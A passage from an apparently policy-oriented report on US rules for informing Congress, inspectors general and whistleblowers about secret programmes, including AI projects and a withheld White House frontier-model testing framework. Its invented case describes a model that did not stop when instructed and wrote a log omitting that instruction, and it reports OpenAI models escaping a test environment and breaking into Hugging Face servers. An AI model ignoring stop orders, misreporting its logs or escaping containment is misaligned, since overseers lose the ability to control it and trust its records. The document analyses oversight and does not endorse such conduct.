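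Her point that the result is preliminary has some merit, since a single bad test of a prototype would probably not be significant. But this looks much more like a significant failure, because analysts have relied on the model for nine weeks and its log is incomplete, so nobody can be sure which recommendations it made after someone told it to stop. The Secretary, as head of the department, has the duty to report such a failure, but cannot consider whether to do so because the deputy secretary told nobody outside her own office.

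Her other reason was that committees leak. Congress addressed this in the National Security Act, which provides that nothing in it counts as authority to withhold information from the intelligence committees on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorised disclosure. However, officials are required to report only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. The two provisions are compatible if "due regard" affects how officials report, for example by letting them brief a few people in a secure room or leave out a source's name, but they are hard to reconcile if it lets officials say nothing at all.

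### Covert action

Covert action is activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. Using a language model to write posts under false names for a foreign audience could qualify. Congress wrote most of the current rules on covert action in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, and their paperwork requirements are stricter than those in any of the rules for secret programmes.

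Section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, requires the President to find that a covert action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security before approving it. The finding must be in writing. If there is no time to write one, someone must record the decision as the President makes it, and a written finding must follow within 48 hours. Except in that emergency case, a finding cannot approve something that has already happened. It also cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute. It must name every agency that will take a significant part in the action, and no agency may spend money on the action without a finding.

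The President must report the finding to both intelligence committees before the action starts. If he decides that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests make it essential to limit access, he may report it only to the chairs and ranking members of those committees and the four party leaders. This group is known as the Gang of Eight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018). The President may also notify other congressional leaders.

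The President also has to explain the restriction in writing. Within 180 days he must either give every member of the two committees access or send the eight a new statement that the limit is still essential. If he reports a finding and his reasons on 1 February 2027, the deadline is 31 July. The section does not cap how many times he can renew the limit. While the limit is in place, he must tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and give them a general description of it. They may learn very little from the description, but they will know there is a finding to ask about.

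If the President tells no one in Congress beforehand, the section requires him to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The Justice Department argued in 1986 that similar words in the earlier law left the President almost free to choose when to notify Congress. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush wrote to the Senate committee that he expected to give any late notice within a few days, but would rely on his constitutional powers if he waited longer. Congress kept the "timely fashion" wording in 1991 without adding a number of days.

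In 2009 the House intelligence committee approved language that would have given the committees, instead of the President, the power to limit briefings to a smaller audience. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, the Obama administration threatened a veto, the Senate left the Gang of Eight in place, and the House eventually accepted the Senate's approach. The 2010 law that followed left the decision with the President but added the 180-day review and the general description for other members.

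One provision particularly useful for AI requires the President to report significant changes to an approved action, and significant new undertakings under it, in the same way as the original finding. In deciding whether an undertaking is significant, he must consider whether it needs wider authority for research, development or operations, and whether it carries a significant risk to life. If an agency first used a model to translate propaganda and later let it choose recipients and write the messages, the agency would have to consider whether it needed to tell Congress again. The rules for special access programmes have no comparable provision.

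### Military operations

The armed forces often report after they act. Section 130f of title 10 in the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to give the congressional defence committees written notice within 48 hours after a sensitive military operation. The definition covers operations to kill or capture specific individuals, to defend American or partner forces, and to free someone from hostile foreign forces. The section does not require the notice to mention whether a model helped to choose the target of a strike.

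Most cyber operations fall outside that definition, so Congress wrote other rules for them. Section 484 in the U.S. Code requires quarterly briefings to the same committees on all offensive and significant defensive military operations in cyberspace, including clandestine ones. Each briefing covers the previous quarter. In 2024, Congress also made its counterterrorism briefings quarterly instead of monthly and expanded them to cover irregular warfare and other sensitive activities.

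A faster rule covers riskier cyber operations. Under section 395 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary must report within 48 hours if the armed forces carry out an operation intended to have a cyber effect on a terrorist organisation or a country the United States is not openly fighting. The rule applies only if someone has determined that the operation carries a medium or high level of at least one listed risk, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection, or if the Secretary thinks notice appropriate. Section 396 separately requires notice within 48 hours when the forces use an approved cyber capability as a weapon.

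An AI-driven operation can still go unreported to Congress for months under these rules. For example, a military unit might send software agents into a foreign port's network on 4 January 2027 to map it and leave a way back in, with planners rating every listed risk as low. Section 130f would not apply, because the unit is not targeting a person, defending itself or rescuing anyone. Section 395 would not apply because of the low ratings, and perhaps also because looking around a network is not a "cyber effect". Section 396 would not require notice, because the unit has not used a weapon. The committees would first hear of the operation at the briefing on the January–March quarter. Section 484 does not fix a date for that briefing, so it could be held as late as 30 June, almost six months after the operation.

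Even then, the intelligence committees might not hear of the operation. The definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities, and in 2018 Congress included clandestine military operations in cyberspace among those activities, in the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. The unit therefore needs no presidential finding, and no one has to tell the Gang of Eight. If the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) entered the same network to disrupt the port secretly, the President would have to make a finding. If the agency only wanted to collect intelligence, it would report to the intelligence committees under the general duty to keep them informed. The agents might take almost identical steps in all three cases.

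The Pentagon has a fair reason to base the threshold on risk. Its cyber units probe networks constantly, and the committees would learn to ignore urgent letters if they received one for every probe. The threshold works less well for AI agents because the risk rating is a forecast, and an agent that chooses its own route through a network is harder to forecast than a programme that follows a script. If planners mistakenly rate an operation "low", the Pentagon no longer has to tell Congress quickly. Section 395 also covers operations determined to "result in" serious collateral effects, which suggests that a rating made afterwards could trigger notice, but someone would have to spot the damage and change the rating. A fixed deadline, such as the 72 hours proposed later for decisions made alone, would not depend on the forecast.

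### The intelligence bills for 2026 and 2027

None of the notice rules described so far requires agencies to notify Congress of a programme because it involves AI. The Intelligence Authorization Act for 2026, which became law in December 2025 as Division F of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), does not appear to add such a requirement. Its AI provisions chiefly concern how intelligence agencies secure, buy and use models. The general rules therefore still determine what agencies must tell Congress about AI programmes.

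Two bills for 2027 followed, both committee texts that Congress can still change. Senator Tom Cotton reported the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) from the intelligence committee on 20 May 2026. The House committee passed its own version on 20 July, and its chairman, Rick Crawford, said in a House Intelligence Committee statement (2026) that it combined strong transparency measures with a particular focus on the global AI race. The House bill would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). This would give the committees an obvious person to question about AI projects, but it would help less with projects they had never heard of, unless Congress also required the officer to report new ones.

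Some duties to report on AI may themselves be secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* has a classified annex, as such reports usually do. Committees use these annexes to give agencies instructions that the public cannot read. An official who finds nothing about AI in the published law should ask the department's lawyers about the annexes before concluding that no notice is due.

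If Congress writes a notification trigger for AI, it could borrow from the covert action rule on significant undertakings. A department would then have to notify the committees that oversee it when people first rely on a system for real decisions, and when a system does not stop when instructed. In the invented case, Congress would have learned of the first of these events nine weeks before the test.

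### The President's claim to control the information

Presidents have signed these laws while denying that Congress can fully bind them. The case they cite most often is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State when the Navy refused him a security clearance. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that a civil service board could not review the merits of the refusal. In its reasoning, the Court wrote that the President's authority to classify information and control access to it comes primarily from his constitutional role as Commander in Chief, and exists apart from any explicit grant by Congress.

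George W. Bush relied on this passage in signing statements, the comments a President issues when he signs a bill. One, in 2004, concerned a defence spending act that barred money for new special access programmes unless the committees had advance notice. Bush treated notice as the President's choice in most situations, saying he could give it as a matter of comity, meaning courtesy between branches of government. But he added that in some situations, especially in wartime, he might have to act promptly while protecting extraordinarily sensitive information.

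Congress's defenders answer that *Egan* was about a labourer's security clearance, and that no committee had requested information and no statute required the Navy to inform one. The Court also said that courts hesitate to intervene in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that Congress has a say. The Constitution also gives Congress its own powers over the armed forces and public money. On this view, a President may have authority to keep secrets without a statute and still have to obey a statute that regulates them.

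Congress has also tried to stop officials from reading its own laws as permission to withhold information from it. *Protection of national security information and other information*, section 3355c of title 50 of the U.S. Code, is one of the provisions on the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President on releasing old secrets. The section preserves the power of agency heads to classify information and to refuse access to special access programmes, but it adds that nothing in those provisions authorises withholding information from Congress. Congress kept that subsection when it amended the section in December 2025. Officials therefore can't cite the Board's provisions as authority for refusing a committee's request, though the subsection doesn't give any committee a right to a particular document.

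The dispute is unlikely to end in a clear court ruling, because individual legislators usually lack standing to sue over injuries to Congress as an institution, and judges prefer to leave the two branches to bargain. The rules tied to spending are therefore more valuable than the rest, since a President can plausibly claim an inherent power to keep a secret but has none to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The 2022 rule on leftover programmes, the 2024 amendment for intelligence agencies and the covert action rules all forbid spending until an official has taken a required step. An official who ignores one of them risks breaking the laws on public money as well as angering a congressional committee.

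Officials below the President can also restrict what Congress learns by making rules about who may speak to it. A 2014 Air Force instruction on special access programmes forbids Air Force employees, and contractors with access, to brief any member of Congress or congressional staff on such a programme without approval from the Pentagon's central office for these programmes. The rule is meant to stop people from describing a restricted programme to staff who lack the clearance, and to let the department keep track of what it has told whom. But it also means that the committee normally hears from people whom the department has chosen. If the invented project were an Air Force programme, an engineer who knew about the failed test could not accompany the official briefer and correct him without that approval.

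The instruction does not cancel any statutory duty to notify Congress and cannot override a law that protects disclosures to Congress. Company staff on an intelligence project have some such protection, because the 1996 provision on nondisclosure agreements applies to people who are not government employees.

### What the informed members can do

A legislator who is briefed on a secret programme may be unable to judge it. On 17 July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on the President's Surveillance Program. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day, he said that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult staff or counsel, so he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter.

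An AI programme would put most members in the same position. They could understand that a model had ignored an instruction, but few could tell whether this was a small logging fault or evidence that the developers could not control the system. The executive branch's conditions for the briefing and each chamber's own rules on secrets limit whether the eight can consult a cleared lawyer or engineer. The section on covert action does not forbid it, so members can try to negotiate the limit. A chair and ranking member could jointly ask for one named technical adviser with a clearance, which is a modest request and awkward to refuse.

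Failing that, they can ask questions that need no technical training, such as whether anyone already relies on the system, what happened the last time it failed, who outside the programme has tested it, and who decided that the rest of the committee should not know. A briefer who can't answer should come back with someone who can. Members should also write down the answers and store the note securely, because the section requires the President to record which members received a restricted finding and when, but not what a briefer told them.

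A written objection is worth making even if it changes nothing, because officials who later defend a programme often say that Congress knew about it. A member who said nothing at the briefing will find that hard to answer, even though the law required no approval and silence has no legal effect. In February 2003 Representative Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wrote to the CIA urging it to reconsider a plan to destroy recordings of a prisoner in its custody. The agency destroyed them in 2005, but her letter left no doubt that a legislator had objected.

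The 180-day review of a restricted covert action gives the notified members a set time to ask the President why the reason for limiting access still applies. They can also press him to open the finding to the whole committee, whose members already have a general description and may be asking questions. A formal request from the committee carries more weight than one from the eight, because the law requires agencies to supply information on a covert action, including its legal basis, when either intelligence committee requests it, though the due-regard clause applies here too. Committees can go further by issuing subpoenas or cutting funding, and can do the same for unclassified programmes.

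As a last resort, a member of Congress can tell the public. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The intelligence committees have a more orderly procedure, which starts with a committee vote to release classified information. If the President objects, the full chamber can decide. A member who acts alone may escape prosecution but can still face discipline from colleagues, and will probably be told fewer secrets afterwards. Publishing a fault like the one in the invented case would also show an adversary how to exploit the model before anyone had repaired it. A member who knew about that fault would do better to insist that the engineers and analysts be told that day.

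## Restricting inspectors general, auditors and insiders' complaints

Even if the deputy secretary tells no committee about the failed test, Congress could still learn of it if the department's inspector general investigates, an outside auditor asks for the test records, or one of the engineers complains. Officials have ways to obstruct each of these people, only some of which require the officials to explain themselves to Congress.

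### Stopping an inspector general

Inspectors general normally choose what to investigate. As a general rule, neither the head of an agency nor the officer next in rank, here the deputy secretary, may prevent an audit, an investigation or a subpoena, according to FedLexGraph's *Inspectors General*. Inspectors general can also see their agency's records directly, subpoena documents and examine contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). An inquiry into the failed test could therefore extend to the company that built the model.

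Congress made an exception for the Pentagon in 1982. Under section 408(b) of title 5, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, the inspector general comes under the Secretary of Defense's direction when the work requires access to information on any of five subjects:

- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence matters
- counterintelligence matters
- criminal investigations by other parts of the department that relate to national security
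- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

A model that sorts intercepted messages is an intelligence matter, and one that helps plan strikes would fall under operational plans. A model that schedules aircraft maintenance probably would not be covered.

The Secretary may forbid the inspector general to open, continue or finish an inquiry, to look at particular information or to issue a subpoena if he determines that the prohibition is necessary to preserve national security interests. He may do this only after the inspector general has decided to take the step in question. The inspector general must report the order within 30 days to several committees of Congress, including both Armed Services committees. The Secretary then has another 30 days to send them his reasons.

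If the Secretary issued an order on 1 February 2027, the inspector general would have until 3 March to report it to the committees, and the Secretary would have until 2 April to explain it. The committees could know for up to a month that he had stopped an inquiry without knowing why. The section sets no date for the order to end and gives the committees no power to lift it.

The deputy secretary would have to persuade the Secretary to issue such an order, which would mean telling him about the test, or show that he had validly delegated the power to her. Either way, Congress would find out that someone had stopped an inquiry.

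### The rules in other agencies

The Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security versions of this power cover more subjects. The Treasury version, in section 412 of the U.S. Code, also covers policy deliberations whose disclosure could move markets, but the Secretary cannot use the power against the separate inspector general for tax. The Justice Department version covers civil as well as criminal investigations, according to the text printed by Counsel Stack. The Homeland Security version also covers counterterrorism, according to PolicyRisk's *Special Provisions Concerning the Department of Homeland Security*.

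These three department heads can also justify an order more easily. They need only determine that the order is necessary to prevent disclosure of information on one of the listed subjects, whereas the Secretary of Defense must find that national security interests require the order.

The Director of the CIA can stop the work of the agency's inspector general to protect vital national security interests (GAO, *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities*, 2009). The Director of National Intelligence has the same power over the inspector general of the intelligence community, whose office Congress created in 2010 to review programmes under the Director's authority. A director who uses this power must send the reasons to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days, and the inspector general may add comments.

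| Inspector general | Main ground for an order | When Congress must have the reasons for an order of 1 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Preserving national security interests | 2 April |
| Treasury | Preventing disclosure of listed information, or significant harm to national interests | 30 days after the inspector general receives them, with no deadline for the Secretary to send them |
| Justice | The same as at the Treasury | The same as at the Treasury |
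| Homeland Security | Preventing disclosure, preserving national security, or preventing significant harm to US interests | 10 March, with the inspector general's own view |
| CIA | Protecting vital national security interests | 8 February |
| Intelligence community | Protecting vital national security interests | 8 February |

The intelligence agencies must explain themselves much sooner than the Pentagon, so the Pentagon can hardly argue that secrecy requires 60 days. Of the four department rules, only Homeland Security's requires the inspector general to say whether he or she agrees. It also provides that the Secretary's power does not limit Congress's right to information.

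Some departments have no such power. GAO's list of those that do included the Postal Service and the Federal Reserve but not the Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons agency. The rules on notifying Congress give that agency more freedom than they give the Pentagon, but its inspector general is harder to stop.

### How often officials have used the power

In 2009, GAO asked the inspectors general of the seven agencies on its list about this power and found that it had been used once. The Justice Department's inspector general had finished a report on claims that officials had protected drug dealers linked to the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua. He planned to publish it on 18 December 1997, according to his office's *The CIA-Contra-Crack Cocaine Controversy* (1998), but Attorney General Janet Reno stopped him and sent a formal letter in January. She explained in the Justice Department's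 *CIA Crack Cocaine Report* (1998) that she wanted to protect a continuing law enforcement operation. The report came out unchanged in July, after the operation ended.

Reno's order is a fairly good model for a withholding decision. She gave a specific reason, the inspector general told Congress the same day, and the restriction ended when the reason no longer applied. But the order delayed publication of a finished inquiry, so it is poor evidence of what happens when a secretary stops an inquiry that has barely begun. GAO's count is also 17 years old, and later notices to Congress may be classified.

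The Department of Homeland Security came close to using the power in 2026. Its general counsel, James Percival, "reminded" the inspector general's staff of section 417, the department's version of the rule, according to a letter from Senator Tammy Duckworth. Duckworth's office (2026) said that no previous Secretary of the department had even threatened to invoke it. A department spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, replied that the section was federal law and applied to Secretary Kristi Noem as it had to her predecessors (The Blaze, *Democrat senator rages when Noem dares to enforce the law*).

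The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote to Congress on 2 March 2026 that no Secretary had ever sent him the written notice the section requires. But his letter, which Senator Gary Peters (2026) attached to one of his own, listed 11 cases in which the department had refused or withdrawn access to information. Noem had also asked for a list of every pending matter, including criminal investigations, so she could consider ending some of them.

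In two of the 11 cases, another intelligence agency had already approved access to a compartment, but Homeland Security's intelligence office, which normally carries out the read-in, refused to do so. One refusal delayed Cuffari's review of how the Secret Service handles threat intelligence, which he had opened after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024.

Percival wanted Inspector General Cuffari to justify his requests under a framework of "six distinct variables". He also accused Cuffari of seeking continuous, unlimited access to all the department's systems, which Cuffari denied. A department can reasonably refuse to leave a counterintelligence database permanently open to outsiders. Cuffari objected that the proposed conditions would have revealed a criminal investigation to people who might be connected with it. According to CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over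 classified airport security risk report*, Percival warned him that reporting the access problems to Congress could be "bad faith and bordering on a material misrepresentation".

Since Noem had not formally invoked section 417, she did not have to give Congress any reasons. An official who wants to avoid scrutiny therefore does better to delay than to issue an order. If an AI tool is in a classified compartment, a programme office can keep an inspector general from examining it by never scheduling the briefing required for access. Congress could close this gap by treating any refusal of access that lasts more than, say, 14 days as a formal order that the Secretary must explain.

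The dispute also bears on how inspectors general should examine AI systems. The Transportation Security Administration gave Cuffari's staff extracts from one database but no direct access, and they could not check whether the extracts were right. In the invented case, the model wrote a log that omitted the instruction to stop. An inspector general with only an extract from that log would see nothing wrong. The office therefore needs the original test records and the ability to run the model itself.

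### Auditors outside the agency

GAO has a broad right to agency records and can sue an agency that refuses to produce them. But it can't sue over records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. For some internal deliberations and law enforcement files, the President or the director of the White House budget office can also block a suit by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work.

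The Justice Department argued in 1988 that GAO had no authority to review intelligence activities, because Congress had given that job to its intelligence committees. In 2010 Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to write rules on GAO's access. Under the resulting 2011 directive, agencies are to cooperate with GAO, but their core intelligence work is generally outside GAO's reviews.

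GAO could test commercial chatbots because anyone can use them. It could probably investigate what the department in the invented case paid for its model, but it would have trouble forcing anyone to hand over the failed test. GAO also has difficulty getting information outside the intelligence agencies. According to CBS News, Senator Chuck Grassley said in March 2026 that GAO had been unable to get Cuffari's classified report on covert tests of airport checkpoints.

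The Obama administration's order also allows ISOO, the office that supervises classification, to review special access programmes. In November 2017 the Air Force issued a directive on these programmes that provided for internal oversight and some access for Congress but left out ISOO. ISOO's director, Mark Bradley, called the omission an error and said he would take it up with the Air Force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *US Air Force Updates Policy on Special Access Programs* (2017).

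The omission had no legal effect, since a directive from one service cannot override a presidential order. But a programme manager is more likely to consult the directive than the order, and might turn ISOO away in good faith. ISOO can judge whether an agency properly classified an AI test, but it isn't set up to assess the model's safety.

### An engineer's complaint

Suppose one of the forty engineers discovers that analysts already rely on the model and that nobody has told Congress about the failed test. She can use the intelligence whistleblower procedure, which is open to contractors as well as government staff. Section 416 of title 5 of the U.S. Code also covers people who have left, if the complaint concerns their time there. Staff of the National Security Agency and several other Pentagon intelligence agencies can complain to the Defense Department's inspector general.

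The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", which can be any of the following:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, as long as it is a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about policy
- a false statement to Congress, or a wilful withholding from Congress, on a material fact about an intelligence activity
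- reprisal against someone for reporting an urgent concern

The engineer has a good case on the second ground, because the deputy secretary deliberately kept the test from the committees. The deputy secretary would reply that a preliminary result is not a material fact, but the nine weeks of use weaken that argument here too.

The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees with any comments. A complaint that appears credible should therefore reach Congress within 21 days.

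If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, or forwards an inaccurate version, the engineer may go to the committees herself. She must first tell the agency head, through the inspector general, and get directions on how to contact the committees securely. This requirement is meant to stop people from taking secrets to Congress insecurely, but it gives the agency head another chance to delay the complaint.

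### The complaint of 2019

In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent. On 26 August he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, who had until 2 September to forward it.

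Maguire consulted the Justice Department instead. Its lawyers concluded that the complaint did not meet the test, because it concerned a President's diplomatic call rather than an intelligence activity under the Director's authority. Maguire also said that the call might be covered by executive privilege, which he had no power to waive.

The lawyers had a reasonable textual argument, since the definition then in force referred to activities within the Director's "responsibility and authority". But their reading let the executive branch overrule the inspector general on a complaint about its own head. Atkinson told the committees on 9 September that the complaint existed, though he could not tell them what it said. That notice allowed them to subpoena it, and they received it on 25 September after considerable public pressure.

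Trump removed Atkinson in April 2020. In 2022, Congress dropped the words about the Director's authority from the law and gave the inspector general sole power to decide what counts as an urgent concern. An official can no longer reject a complaint because the activity was outside the Director's authority. This should help with AI, since several agencies and the White House may all use one model, but a President could still claim privilege.

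### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

A more recent complaint seems to have stalled at a later stage. It is classified, so the public knows about it only from press reports and statements by the people involved. Its allegations remain unproven.

According to those reports, in May 2025 an intelligence employee accused Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, of restricting an intelligence report for political reasons. The complaint also accused her office's lawyers of not referring a possible crime to the Justice Department. The acting inspector general did not find the allegation against Gabbard credible and reached no conclusion on the one against the lawyers. The employee still wanted to take the complaint to Congress, but that required security directions from Gabbard, whom the complaint accused. Senior legislators reportedly saw a redacted version only in February 2026.

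Gabbard called the accusations baseless. She said the inspector general first told her in December that she needed to give directions, and that she then acted immediately. She also said the law sets no deadline when an inspector general has not found a complaint credible. The employee's lawyer and some Democrats in Congress disputed her account and accused her of holding back the complaint.

Even if Gabbard was right on every point, the procedure is flawed because an agency head should not control the route for a complaint about herself. In such cases, the inspector general could give the security directions within the same seven days that an agency head has to forward a credible complaint. In the invented case, the engineer's complaint would go to the Secretary rather than the deputy secretary, which is better as long as the Secretary doesn't delegate it to his deputy.

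### Removing the inspector general

All these procedures rely on an inspector general who is willing to report a superior to Congress. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general by email, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. The emails gave "changing priorities" as the reason, according to *Undoing Accountability*, a critical report by Pasternak (2026) for the advocacy group Public Citizen.

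A President may remove an inspector general, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, substantive reasons specific to the case. Trump dismissed inspectors general without giving this notice and called the dismissals standard practice. The Justice Department argued in court that Congress could not limit his constitutional removal power by imposing such requirements.

Legis1 notes that a federal court held that the administration had broken the law. In that September 2025 ruling, however, Judge Ana Reyes declined to reinstate the inspectors general who had sued, partly because the President could give notice and lawfully dismiss them again a month later. The notice rule can therefore delay a removal and force the President to give reasons, but a President who ignores it may still succeed in removing an inspector general.

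Pasternak counts at least four more dismissals since then. René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Education Department, told House committees in a May 2025 letter that the department was denying her office documents and staff. Trump removed her less than two weeks later. Her removal might well make another inspector general hesitate to report a blocked inquiry, although the timing doesn't prove that the letter was the cause. Such hesitation matters more at the Pentagon than elsewhere, because the inspector general has to file the first report to Congress, and the Secretary's 30 days to explain don't begin until then.

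The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department also lost 19 per cent of its staff between the end of 2024 and July 2026, according to *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). Few auditors know how to test a language model, and a shrinking office will find it harder to recruit those who do.

### The Pentagon's testing office

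The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the officials who buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the director's office, saying they would save money. The office lost about 74 per cent of its staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget, Military Times reports. GAO warned in June 2026 that the Pentagon's push to field new weapons would outpace the office's ability to find problems before the weapons reached troops.

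The office then took its public reports off its website, including some that had been available for years. Readers now need an identity card issued by the department to read them. A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. In August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation, arguing that publication helps get dangerous faults fixed. According to Military Times, the law requires the office to publish the annual reports it sends to Congress.

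The official's concern is reasonable for new findings, and the office could address it by publishing the sensitive ones in a restricted edition. The concern is a weak reason for removing old reports, since any capable adversary will have kept copies. The people most likely to lose access are researchers and engineers outside the department, including those at AI companies who might have learned from faults in earlier systems.

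The staff cuts are probably a more serious loss for military AI than the secrecy. Commanders and committees can still learn of problems from a secret report, but only if someone has done the test. AI models also need testing more often than aircraft do, and the office has about a quarter of its former staff to do it.

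## Keeping an unclassified AI policy private

The Pentagon's testing office restricted its old reports without having to classify them. In August 2026, the White House similarly declined to publish its finished rules for testing frontier AI models (the most capable ones), though it had discussed them with a few companies. Because it did not classify the rules, it did not have to give written reasons for withholding them, at least until someone sued.

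### What the White House kept back

The rules come from the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to produce a classified process and a voluntary framework, in consultation with White House and Commerce officials. The process would measure a model's cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release, and selected "trusted partners" would also get it early. The order did not call for the framework to be classified.

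CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that on 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that officials would discuss it with industry the next day, but did not describe it. An official reportedly told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

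The nonprofit Protect Democracy later sued for the framework's text. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects what the press had learned. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, where officials from several parts of the administration review it and the company restricts its own employees' access.

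It is unclear who decided against publication. The order names the officials who had to write the framework, but the explanation in August came from someone reporters did not identify. In its complaint of 1 September, Protect Democracy alleged that Congress had not seen the rules either. The laws on notifying Congress of secret programmes probably would not have applied, since a voluntary testing scheme is hard to describe as a special access programme or anything similar.

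The secrecy matters more than the word "voluntary" suggests, because a developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model will presumably remember what happened to Anthropic in June. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export control office gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive, and the company suspended two of its models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

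### Whether the secrecy is justified

The government has good reasons to keep its tests secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them, and an adversary who knew which attacks the government tests for could guess which ones it has overlooked. Companies also share information about unreleased products and customers, and may stop volunteering it if competitors can read it. A Semafor commentary adds that the scheme's real value may be to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, for attack as well as defence, which any government would want to keep private.

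These reasons support classifying the benchmarks and protecting company files. They are weaker reasons for hiding the procedure, such as who reviews a model, what a developer must provide and how a firm becomes a trusted partner. The same commentary suggests a less flattering explanation: the government does not yet have much to hide, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. If so, secrecy mainly spares officials embarrassment, which would not justify classifying the text.

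Critics contrast the framework with drug approval and car safety, where regulators don't use secret methods. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what standard a model met or whether officials held its competitors to the same one. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) describes a September letter in which more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The signatories argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories, since the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its previews. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

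The disadvantage is probably greatest for a small company with a closed model, which cannot tell whether its next model will qualify. Its customers cannot find out why a rival received another developer's model first. Open-source developers have some reassurance from reports that the scheme does not cover open models.

Independent testers complain instead that they cannot know which failures the federal review looks for, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap that they assume it fills. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks, but those evaluators cannot know whether the review looks for the same failure.

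The White House could answer most of these objections by publishing the procedure and keeping the benchmarks in a classified annex. The June order already divides the material roughly this way.

### A letter from the minority

Members of Congress who want an unpublished document usually start with a letter, which can compel little. In October 2026, for example, Representatives Raskin and Garcia wrote about the President's use of chatbots and asked for a briefing by 11 November on how the White House keeps chatbot prompts and answers, what its supplier contracts provide, how it detects breaches of its rules and who can see the data. According to FedScoop, they were responding to reports that President Trump had spent hours with Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, in December 2025 and had asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president.

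The White House was free to ignore the deadline because Raskin and Garcia, as members of the minority, could not issue a subpoena on their own. The Justice Department has maintained since 2017 that individual members, including ranking members, have no oversight authority unless their chamber or committee delegates it. A letter can still persuade an administration that has little to hide. It also puts officials on notice that someone wants the records, which makes it harder for them to justify deleting them.

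Raskin and Garcia argued that the prompts and answers fall under the Presidential Records Act of 1978. The Act makes a President's official records public property and requires him to preserve them, but he controls access to them while he is in office. The public generally cannot request them until five years after he leaves, which for Trump would mean 2034, and he can restrict some categories, including confidential advice, for up to 12 years. The two members can therefore use the Act to argue that the White House must keep the prompts and answers, but it gives them no right to read those records now. The duty to preserve the records may also be hard to enforce if the only copy is on a supplier's servers.

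The minority has a stronger option under a little-used 1928 law, which provides that an executive agency "shall submit" information within the House oversight committee's jurisdiction if any seven committee members request it. Garcia and six colleagues could use it to ask the Treasury or Commerce Department for the testing framework. The law probably does not cover the President's own staff, and the courts have never settled whether members can sue to enforce it. The Supreme Court agreed to decide that question in 2023, but the members who had sued dropped their case before it ruled.

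### Committee requests, subpoenas and money

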